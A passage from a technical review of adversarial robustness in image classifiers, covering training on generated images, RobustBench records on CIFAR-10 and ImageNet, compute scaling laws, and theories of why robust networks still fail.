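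On ImageNet, the group added 5 million generated images and kept 80% of each batch real. The gain was 2.27 points after 100 epochs but only 0.86 after 200, so faster learning may explain part of the early gain. A 50-layer ResNet gained 0.18 points after 200 epochs. Gowal and colleagues saw this small gain as support for their theory that smaller networks benefit less from an imperfect generator. Sehwag and colleagues also gained only 0.3 points on ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and changes of up to 2/255.

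The small gains may also have other causes. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so the 5 million generated images were only about four times as many. For CIFAR-10, the ratio was 20 in the standard experiment and 2,000 in the largest. Larger pictures from 1,000 classes are also harder to generate. Neither team tested which of these factors mattered most.

### Generators as a source of attacks

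Before the group used generators to enlarge the training set, it had tried using them to define the attack, because small pixel changes leave out most of the variation that a classifier has to handle in practice, such as different lighting or makeup.

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) uses StyleGAN, an earlier version of StyleGAN2. StyleGAN builds an image from a list of codes. Some control coarse features, such as the pose of a face, and others control fine ones, such as its colors. Adversarial mixing first searches for codes that reproduce a given photograph. It keeps the coarse codes, replaces the fine ones with those of a random image, then adjusts them by gradient steps until the classifier makes a mistake. The classifier trains on the resulting image with the original photograph's label.

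This search helps most when some variations are rare. In one experiment, the team colored handwritten digits red, green or blue and trained a linear classifier to read them. When 99.9% of the digits used to train the generator were red, replacing the fine codes at random gave 53.56% accuracy on test digits split evenly among the colors, while adversarial mixing gave 85.00%. When the generator's training colors were balanced, random replacement did better, with 88.55% compared with 85.07%.

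On a large collection of celebrity portraits, adversarial mixing raised the accuracy of a smile detector from 90.22% to 92.29%, which removed about a fifth of its errors. Adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 8/255 instead lowered the accuracy to 89.29%. Whether robustness conflicts with clean accuracy therefore depends on which changes the classifier learns to ignore. But someone has to know in advance that changing the fine codes won't change the label, as it could for a classifier of hair color.

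The second method, AdversarialAugment, deals with corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) described it in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. It uses networks that take an image and return nearly the same image, such as ones trained for compression or sharpening. Slightly changing such a network's parameters distorts the image it returns. AdversarialAugment uses projected gradient descent to find the parameter changes that most mislead the classifier. It limits the change in each layer to a fixed fraction of that layer's size, 1.5% in their CIFAR-10 example, so that the image still shows the same object.

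Calian and colleagues tested AdversarialAugment on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption. Combined with two earlier augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, it reached a mean corruption error of 7.83%. DeepAugment had reached 8.11% and AugMix 10.90%, so most of the protection against these corruptions was already available without an adversarial search. The search helped more against deliberate pixel changes, where they reported a significant improvement over both earlier methods.

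## How far more data and compute have raised robust accuracy since 2021

In 2021 the DeepMind group's best CIFAR-10 models reached 66.56% robust accuracy with web images and 66.10% with generated ones. The record has since risen to 73.71%, and every model that raised it trained on images from newer diffusion models.

### The record from 2018 to 2026

Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues achieved the first large gain in robust accuracy with *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Later that year, Peng and colleagues raised it slightly further in *Robust Principles* by redesigning the Wide ResNet. The table shows the main gains at ε = 8/255, using the lowest score that RobustBench lists for each model.

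| Date | Method | Additional images | Network (parameters) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry's adversarial training | none | WRN-34-10 (46 million) | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | none | WRN-34-10 (46 million) | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon's robust self-training | 500,000 from the web | WRN-28-10 (36 million) | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | DeepMind's combined recipe | 500,000 from the web | WRN-70-16 (267 million) | 65.87% |
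| March 2021 | The same with CutMix | 500,000 from the web | WRN-70-16 (267 million) | 66.56% |
| February 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | WRN-70-16 (267 million) | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 50 million generated | modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | WRN-94-16 (366 million) | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy also rose, from 88.74% for DeepMind's best model with generated images to 93.68% for the current leader. The non-robust WRN-28-10 in the same ranking has 94.78%, so robustness now comes with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy, about 1.1 percentage points instead of 6.0.

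The 2024 model leads both RobustBench's public ranking and the list of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues maintain. Two other results have appeared to beat it.

One is *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds an operation that suppresses small variations in a network's features. As on CIFAR-100, the gain disappeared under an adapted attack. With the operation, the leader's score rose to 75.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 73.10% under the adapted attack. Peng's model rose from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack but fell to 68.94% under the adapted attack. Both models were therefore less robust than they had been without the operation.

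The other competing result, 74.97%, is harder to judge. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They described it as a gain of 3.9 points over earlier models, which implies a comparison with Peng's 71.07% rather than the 73.71% from 2024. RobustBench's ranking doesn't include their model. In a 2026 comparison, Huang and colleagues put one of Wu and Song's transformers, ViT-B/2, at 71.31% under AutoAttack, so the 74.97% presumably comes from a different model or test.

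Progress on other benchmarks has been similar. Wang's method reached 84.97% against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with DeepMind's 82.32%. On CIFAR-100, it leads RobustBench with 42.66%, eight points above DeepMind's best result with generated images and almost six above DeepMind's best with web images.

### What the additional compute bought

Bartoldson's group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, found a simple rule for the cost of an adversarial training run:

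operations ≈ 7,822 × parameters × images seen

An operation is one addition or multiplication, and an image counts again each time the network trains on it. The rule was accurate to within 1% for all 233 combinations of network and dataset that Bartoldson and colleagues checked.

The constant is large for two reasons. First, a Wide ResNet applies each weight at many positions in an image. Its three groups of layers work on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions. Most of the weights are in the last group, so the average is about 146 positions per weight, with one multiplication and one addition at each. Second, adversarial training needs the equivalent of 27 forward passes per image, compared with three for ordinary training. The ten attack steps take 20 of them, the prediction on the clean image takes one and the parameter update takes six. The constant is therefore 2 × 146 × 27, or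 roughly 7,900.

DeepMind's largest 2021 run trained 267 million parameters on 100 million images, so it cost 7,822 × 267 million × 100 million, or about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. The same rule gives the cost of the later runs:

| Run | Parameters | Images seen | Operations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2021 | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
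| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71% |

The first three runs used about the same amount of compute, yet robust accuracy rose by 5.5 points across them. Only the last 2.1 points came with more compute, about seven times what DeepMind used. Most of the progress since 2021 has therefore come from using the same amount of compute better.

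Wang's group kept DeepMind's architecture and training length but drew its images from EDM, a newer diffusion model. In a smaller comparison, a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with one million generated images also scored higher with Wang's recipe (63.35%) than in DeepMind's study (60.73%). The newer images may not explain the whole gain, because the recipes differ in other ways. Wang's uses label smoothing, for example, which hadn't helped in DeepMind's tests.

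Bartoldson's group made the next gain by choosing a better network size. It calculated that Wang's network was too large for the compute used to train it, and got a higher score by training a network less than a third of the size on more images. Another of the group's networks, trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, reached 71.7%. The classifier hardly needed the original photographs, although the generators had learned from them.

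### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Researchers had already used such laws to plan the training of language models. The one for adversarial training adds the quality of the generated images:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images seen. The group defined image quality as 1/FID, so a perfect generator, with an FID of 0, has unlimited quality. Writing out how B′ and E′ depend on FID and putting in the fitted values gives

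L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

- Model size. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size. Doubling the number of parameters reduces it by about 15%.
- Data amount. The second term is the loss due to the limited number of images. Doubling D also reduces it by about 15%.
- Irreducible loss. The third term stays the same however large the network and the dataset become. Only better images reduce it, from 0.56 at an FID of 1.65, the best of the generators tested, to 0.48 at an FID of 0.

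The negative exponent makes the second term smaller for worse images, which means that adding more images helps less when they are poor. The third term grows as the images get worse, so over the range tested they still give a higher total loss.

To fit the law, the group trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on five dataset sizes from 5 million to 100 million images. It estimated the effect of image quality from three more generators and tested the law on two generators it had left out of the fit. The predictions matched those runs well.

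A second formula converts the loss into accuracy:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

For the record model, with 366 million parameters, 500 million images and an FID of 1.65, the law's three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. Their sum, 0.70, corresponds to an accuracy of about 73.6%. The model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, but the law predicts accuracy under a weaker PGD test, which usually gives a score about one point higher. The prediction was therefore roughly one point too low.

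About four fifths of the record model's predicted loss is irreducible with images of that quality. Even an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many such images would reach only about 84% accuracy. If the images were also perfect, the third term would be 0.48 and accuracy would be 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90% that the group reports.

Under the scaling law, the best use of a fixed compute budget is to increase the number of parameters and images at about the same rate, much as for language models. In a different fit by the same group, for very poor-quality images, it was best to put most of any additional compute into a larger network. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, and it then takes less compute to run.

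### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The group estimates that people also classify about 90% of these attacked images correctly. Reaching that level by scaling up current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is nearly five billion times as many as DeepMind's 2021 run used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

The law is most reliable close to the runs it was fitted to. The formulas predict that a training run with images of the same quality and ten times the record model's compute would gain about 2.4 points, in line with the gain from the last sevenfold increase.

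The estimate of 10³⁰ is much less certain. The fitted runs used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of three powers of ten, and the estimate extends the curve almost ten powers of ten beyond the largest run. The curve is also nearly flat at that scale. With perfect images, the fitted formulas give 88.0% at 10²⁸ operations and 88.7% at 10³⁰, so a difference of less than a point in the human score could change the required compute a hundredfold.

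The height of the plateau is also uncertain. The group fitted a second, more complicated formula, in which poor images limit the benefit of more data sooner. Its irreducible loss with perfect images is 0.52, which puts the plateau at about 87%. Both plateau estimates assume that accuracy keeps rising in a straight line as the loss falls below 0.7, where there were hardly any measurements. The line can't hold all the way to zero loss, where it would give an accuracy of 126%.

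Any prediction for perfect images is also an extrapolation, and FID is an imperfect guide to how much generated images help, as DeepMind's comparison of StyleGAN2 with DDPM showed. Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest that image quality may not be the main reason diffusion images help.

The scaling law describes one family of networks and one training recipe. A better method would change its constants, and the equal-compute runs from 2021 to 2024 show how much difference that can make. The law is good evidence that gaining more than a few points by scaling the 2024 recipe alone would take a very large amount of compute, but it is much weaker evidence about the best accuracy that any method could reach.

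Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues had come to a similar view in a smaller study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Their scaling law had no term for the quality of the generated images, so it couldn't separate a shortage of compute from a shortage of good data.

### Using a diffusion model's internal features

One way to get more out of a diffusion model is to use what it computes along the way, as well as its finished images. To remove noise from a picture, the model has to pick out the features that survive the noise, such as the outline of a horse. Huang's group used these internal features to guide a robust classifier. A training step has four parts:

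1. Attack a training image with ten steps of PGD, as usual, and pass the attacked copy through the classifier.
2. Add a little noise to the clean image, pass it through a diffusion model whose parameters stay fixed, and record the model's internal features.
3. Use a small additional network to translate the classifier's features into a form comparable with the diffusion model's.
4. Update the classifier and the small network to lower the usual TRADES loss and make the two sets of features more similar.

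The loss is

total loss = TRADES loss − 1.2 × similarity

where the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The classifier doesn't need the diffusion model after training, and on CIFAR-10 the method adds only about 4% to the training time.

| Generated images | Network | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
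| none | WRN-34-10 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 71.31% | 72.03% |

The gains exceeded the variation across three runs, which was at most 0.2 points. But they shrank from 2.4 points without generated images to between 0.5 and 0.8 with them, probably because the images already contain much of what the diffusion model has learned. Gains were larger against ℓ2 attacks, which the networks hadn't trained against. When training used one million generated images, accuracy against these attacks rose from 66.70% to 69.19%.

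Huang and colleagues also tested whether good features from other models would help. They trained an ordinary classifier on noisy images, using the same architecture as the diffusion model's encoder, and used its features as the target. Robust accuracy was 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without alignment. On ImageNet, training collapsed when they used features from three well-known self-supervised or image-text models. Learning to remove noise therefore seems to matter, although these tests don't show which property of the features helps.

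The diffusion features aren't robust enough by themselves. A linear classifier trained directly on them withstood very small changes better than an ordinary network, but was far less robust than an adversarially trained network against changes up to the usual limit.

### ImageNet and web-scale training

Huang's group also trained two networks on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255. Both started from parameters pretrained on other images with DINOv3, a self-supervised method.

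| Training | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.40% | 51.62% |
| With alignment | 51.77% | 52.95% |
| With 4 million generated images | 54.34% | 54.88% |
| With both | 56.42% | 55.53% |

Generated images alone added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and 3.3 for the transformer. In 2021 the DeepMind group gained only 0.86 points on ImageNet from 5 million generated images. The newer study used slightly fewer images, so having too few can't be the only reason for the small gain in 2021. Better generators are a likely reason for the larger gains, but the networks and their pretraining also changed.

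Adversarially trained models have been slower to scale up than other image models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* criticizes the field for concentrating on small networks such as the 50-layer ResNet and on small, low-resolution datasets such as CIFAR-10. It proposes a strategy meant to reduce computation enough to make adversarial training practical for giant models and web-scale data.

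In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 large image models that had no adversarial training. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers altered ImageNet pictures with color shifts, geometric masks, blur and other visible changes, then measured how often each model misclassified pictures it had previously classified correctly.

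This failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the larger models had usually trained on more data, so the two effects were mixed together. When the team separated them, it got

failure rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

At a given model size, ten times as much data was therefore worth less than half a point.

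Careful data selection may matter more than the amount of data. DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, compared with the roughly 20% the formula predicts. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images did almost as well. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

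These results don't carry over directly to CIFAR-10 at 8/255. None of the attacks used a model's gradients to find its weak points, and an ordinary model can do well on masked and blurred images but misclassify almost every image under PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues call for tests with gradient-based attacks. They also cite a 2023 study by Naman Singh and colleagues in which larger models were generally more robust on ImageNet under AutoAttack, so at least the benefit of model size appears in both kinds of test.

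### Language models

Scale alone hasn't consistently made language models harder to attack, although larger models did better on ordinary tasks, according to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, 2025). For a model of fixed size, attackers currently gain more from additional compute than defenders do. But defensive training improves faster with compute in larger models, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage. Like the estimate for CIFAR-10, this projection depends on current trends continuing well beyond the models tested.

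## What the remaining errors are

The best CIFAR-10 model, the WRN-94-16 from Lawrence Livermore, still fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it gets 632 of those images wrong without any attack. The attack causes the other 1,997 errors. Researchers disagree about why. The attack may remove the evidence for the correct label, robustness may conflict with accuracy, the networks may be too small, or they may assign far too many images to each class.

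### Images that no longer show their label

The benchmark assumes that changing pixel values by up to 8/255 never changes what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 attacked images that their model had misclassified. Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then did the same for the original images.

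On average, the people labeled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25 percentage points lower than for the original images. GPT-4 labeled 44% correctly. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, often because the attack had added features of a bird, deer or dog. The other invalid images were too unclear to recognize.

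The team's estimate of human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The 7,371 images are the ones that the model classified correctly. Nobody showed them to the raters, and the team assumed that people would get them all right. The 1,675 is the average number that a person labeled correctly among the other 2,629. Dropping the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to

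7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

Invalid images account for 28% of the model's errors. Removing them does not narrow the gap between the model and people, because it also raises the estimate of human performance, to 96.46%. The gap is 16.8 points with the invalid images and 17.0 points without them.

The study was small, and its raters knew what it was about because they belonged to the research team. If the 25-point difference is accurate, they also mislabeled roughly 11% of the original images, so perhaps a third of their mistakes on attacked images would have happened without an attack. A stricter rule for validity would have rejected more images.

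The team looked for invalid images only among the model's failures, which slightly inflates its score on valid images. If 100 of the 7,371 images it classified correctly were also invalid, that score would be 79.27%. A more serious problem is that AutoAttack's changes were designed to fool the network, not people. The human estimate therefore isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, and an attack aimed at human vision might lower it.

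Invalid images may become more common as models improve. Most meaningless changes don't affect a robust network's output, so a successful attack has to alter something meaningful in the picture. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, which found that people are easier to fool with images made by attacking a robust network. Invalid images can also arise during training. In one example, the weaker attack used in training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network would then have had to learn to label as a horse.

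### Ignoring changes that matter

A network could get a perfect score on RobustBench even if some attacked images were invalid, meaning that the attack had changed what people see in them, because RobustBench keeps the original labels. If an attack made a horse look like a dog to everyone, a network that still answered "horse" would be marked correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this failure excessive invariance. The paper's examples change the correct answer but not the network's, which is the opposite of what ordinary adversarial examples do.

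The researchers used an algorithm to alter MNIST digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, it found a similar 3 in the training set, shifted and rotated it to line up with the 8, and copied over some of the differences. Forty people then labeled the results. With changes of up to 0.4 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 images. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, the raters agreed on a new label for 88% of them.

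A mathematical proof showed that one network classified at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. But the network agreed with the raters on only 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where people no longer saw that digit.

Robust networks did worse than an undefended one on digits that people relabeled after the images were changed. For changes of up to 0.3, the undefended network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. That comparison uses only about 20 images, but across a range of training limits, networks trained to withstand larger changes also agreed with people less often.

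The underlying problem is that pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice. A change that replaces a small object can be the same size as random noise that nobody sees, so any single limit on pixel distance will be too strict for some changes and too loose for others. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance measure that always matches human judgment is as hard as solving the classification task.

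The MNIST limits are about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so these results don't show that excessive invariance is common at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues mention earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson's invalid images suggest that much smaller changes can fool people when the attacked network is robust.

### Does robustness conflict with accuracy?

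In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust, however much data it is trained on. Each input has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of each mean, which makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

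They proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More training images don't raise this limit, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the data distribution.

This trade-off probably doesn't explain many of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10. The leading model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. If CIFAR-10 followed this formula, those two scores would require p to be at least 92%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would then reach at least 92% on both measures, so even in this artificial setting, the trade-off would not be what limits the model to 74% robust accuracy.

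In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict on real images. If two photographs from different classes were within 2 × 8/255, or 0.063, of each other, an attacker could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could be right about both. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images from different classes are 0.220 apart.

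Yang and colleagues proved that if every possible image of each class is separated like this, assigning an input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. But nobody has the complete set of images that this classifier needs. The measured distances are also only between photographs in the dataset. An attacked horse photograph that looks like a dog to people is still within 8/255 of the original, so the classes are no longer separated if "dog" includes every image that people would call a dog.

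A robust classifier can also exist but be impossible to learn from the available images, as in Schmidt's Gaussian problem. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are problems where this happens even though a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn. These problems are artificial, like the one that Tsipras and colleagues built, but their difficulty comes from having too little data.

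Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also blamed limited data, and explained how additional correct examples can make a model less accurate. Take a linear model with two unknown weights whose true values are 1 and 0.2. Before seeing any examples, the learner sets both to zero. It then gets one correct example showing that the weights add up to 1.2. Many learning methods choose the smallest weights that fit, so the learner sets both to 0.6, which moves the second weight further from its true value.

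The new example moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1.4 to 1.76. Adversarial training may do something similar by forcing a network to fit the immediate surroundings of each training image, which makes it fit the broader pattern less well.

Unlabeled data can prevent this because they show how much each feature varies. The learner can choose, from the weights that add up to 1.2, those whose predictions on unlabeled inputs are closest to its original predictions. In the example, these weights are about 1.09 and 0.11, and the error drops to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training with unlimited unlabeled data never increases clean error and lowers robust error to the same level.

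Their CIFAR-10 results partly agree with the theorem. Robust accuracy here is under 20-step PGD, and the web images are Carmon's 500,000.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Mądry's method | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with web images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Mądry's method, with web images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with web images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

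Web images raised clean and robust accuracy for both robust methods, so the trade-off between the two accuracies isn't fixed. But clean accuracy remained below that of ordinary training. With Mądry's method, the gap shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6 when the robust and ordinary networks were both trained with the web images.

The two groups disagree about what happens as labeled data increase. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helps clean accuracy when there are few training images and hurts it when there are many, while Raghunathan and colleagues found that the harm shrinks with more images. Both could be right, because Yifei Min and colleagues, whom Raghunathan and colleagues cite, proved for simple models that under a weak attack the harm first grows and then disappears as data increase. They also proved that the harm never disappears if the attack is strong enough to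 change the true answer.

The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of change. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and to 95.8% when they added web images. For pixel changes, the loss in clean accuracy has since fallen to about one point for the leading model. The evidence therefore favors a shortage of data over an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness, though it can't rule out a small conflict that remains with unlimited data.

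### Are the networks too small?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit them at all. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. A small L means that small changes to an image have small effects. For n training examples with d values each and a model with p parameters, the law is roughly

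L ≥ √(nd / p)

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a small L takes about nd.

The proof starts by bounding the probability that one fixed smooth function fits random labels. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property related to isoperimetry, so the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent, very roughly, e^p different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

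Bubeck and Sellke applied this to ImageNet in what they called a highly speculative discussion. They guessed that the effective dimension of images, meaning their number of independent degrees of freedom, was about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. From this they estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion at the time, so the lack of robust ImageNet models might simply be because nobody had trained a large enough network.

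That conclusion depends heavily on the guess. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Using 40 for all 14 million images would require 560 million parameters, which existing networks already had. They warn that such estimates may not suit the law, because a tightly packed set of images can behave as if it had more dimensions.

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million even if every pixel value counts as a dimension. DeepMind's WRN-70-16 has 267 million parameters, so by this rough count it was large enough for the 50,000 training images. It still reached only 57% robust accuracy without additional images. The law gives only the minimum number of parameters a smooth fit requires, so this result doesn't contradict it, but the law can't explain that model's errors.

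With 300 million generated images, though, even an effective dimension of 30 would put nd at 9 billion, about 25 times the number of parameters in the leading network. But the law applies only to models that fit their training data so closely that they must have memorized some of the noise in the labels. The leading network saw most of its generated images only once or twice, so it probably didn't memorize many. Bubeck and Sellke noted that stopping training early could avoid the need for a huge model.

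The law also concerns training error and worst-case smoothness, whereas the benchmark measures robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between the two "a fantastic open problem". The law uses ℓ2 distance, though they expected a version for ℓ∞ to hold.

Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024) later proved the law for a broader family of losses in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without the assumption about the data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* took up the open problem, using a bound from that line of work in which L grows only as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so in practice the bound hardly restricts anything.

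The DeepMind group found in 2020 that larger networks help. But under the scaling law fitted in 2024, less than a tenth of the leading model's loss comes from its limited size, so size is probably a minor cause of the remaining errors.

### Do networks accept too many images?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For the class "cat", this includes images that look nothing like a cat. If the set is so large that every image is close to some member of it, a small change will be enough to make the network call any picture a cat.

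To sample the set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then measured the samples' dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ along the samples' main directions:

dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.4. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbors, and it underestimates the dimension of large sets.

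For an ordinary WRN-28-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues instead compare the 3,060 with about 20, but the 20 comes from the nearest-neighbor measure, which gives at least 500 for the network. The difference is very large on both measures. Most of the samples look like noise to people.

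Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from an undefended one to the leader at the time, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds that were further from random noise. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, samples grown from noise were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer. The pattern was similar on ImageNet.

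Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes adversarial examples, but the results from the 18 networks show only a correlation. None of the networks was trained to reduce the dimension. Adversarial training could make a network more robust and, as a side effect, shrink the set of images it accepts.

The measurements may also exaggerate the relationship. Robust networks are less confident in general, typically 60% to 70% on test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. The 90% threshold is therefore much stricter for robust networks. The samples also start as random noise, which varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If an ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change to that noise, the samples' measured dimension will be close to 3,072 whatever the shape of the set. The high dimension could therefore largely reflect the short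 distance.

The causal argument relies on a simplified model in which each manifold is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. The usual attack, which changes every value in the image by 8/255, moves the image a squared distance of only about 3, so it doesn't reach the ellipsoid even at the highest dimension.

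A direct test would train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds without attacking their training images, then measure whether robust accuracy rose. Until someone does this, the dimension is best seen as a symptom rather than a cause. It does show that even the most robust networks have not learned class boundaries as people see them. Explanations based on invalid images or a shortage of parameters wouldn't predict this.

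### Attacks outside the limit

All these explanations concern changes within a fixed limit, and robustness can disappear quickly beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues note that MNIST networks trained against changes of up to 0.3 withstand very few attacks at 0.4. They also cite three studies from 2019 in which networks that became more robust to one type of small change became less robust to others.

Some protection carries over, as it did from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 attacks in Huang's experiments. This overlap is unsurprising because both attacks make small changes to pixel values. There is less reason to expect protection against a rotation, which can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. In experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 0.2% when the attacker could choose the worst rotation and shift. Training against rotations raised accuracy under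 this attack to 73.9%. The group didn't try the attack on networks trained against pixel changes. For natural variation, DeepMind's smile detector became slightly less accurate after adversarial training on pixel changes.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that the usual threat model poorly matches real attackers. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter, for example, has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of the original. The picture only has to pass the filter and still be recognizable to viewers. The attacker could crop it, rotate it, add a border or choose a different picture.

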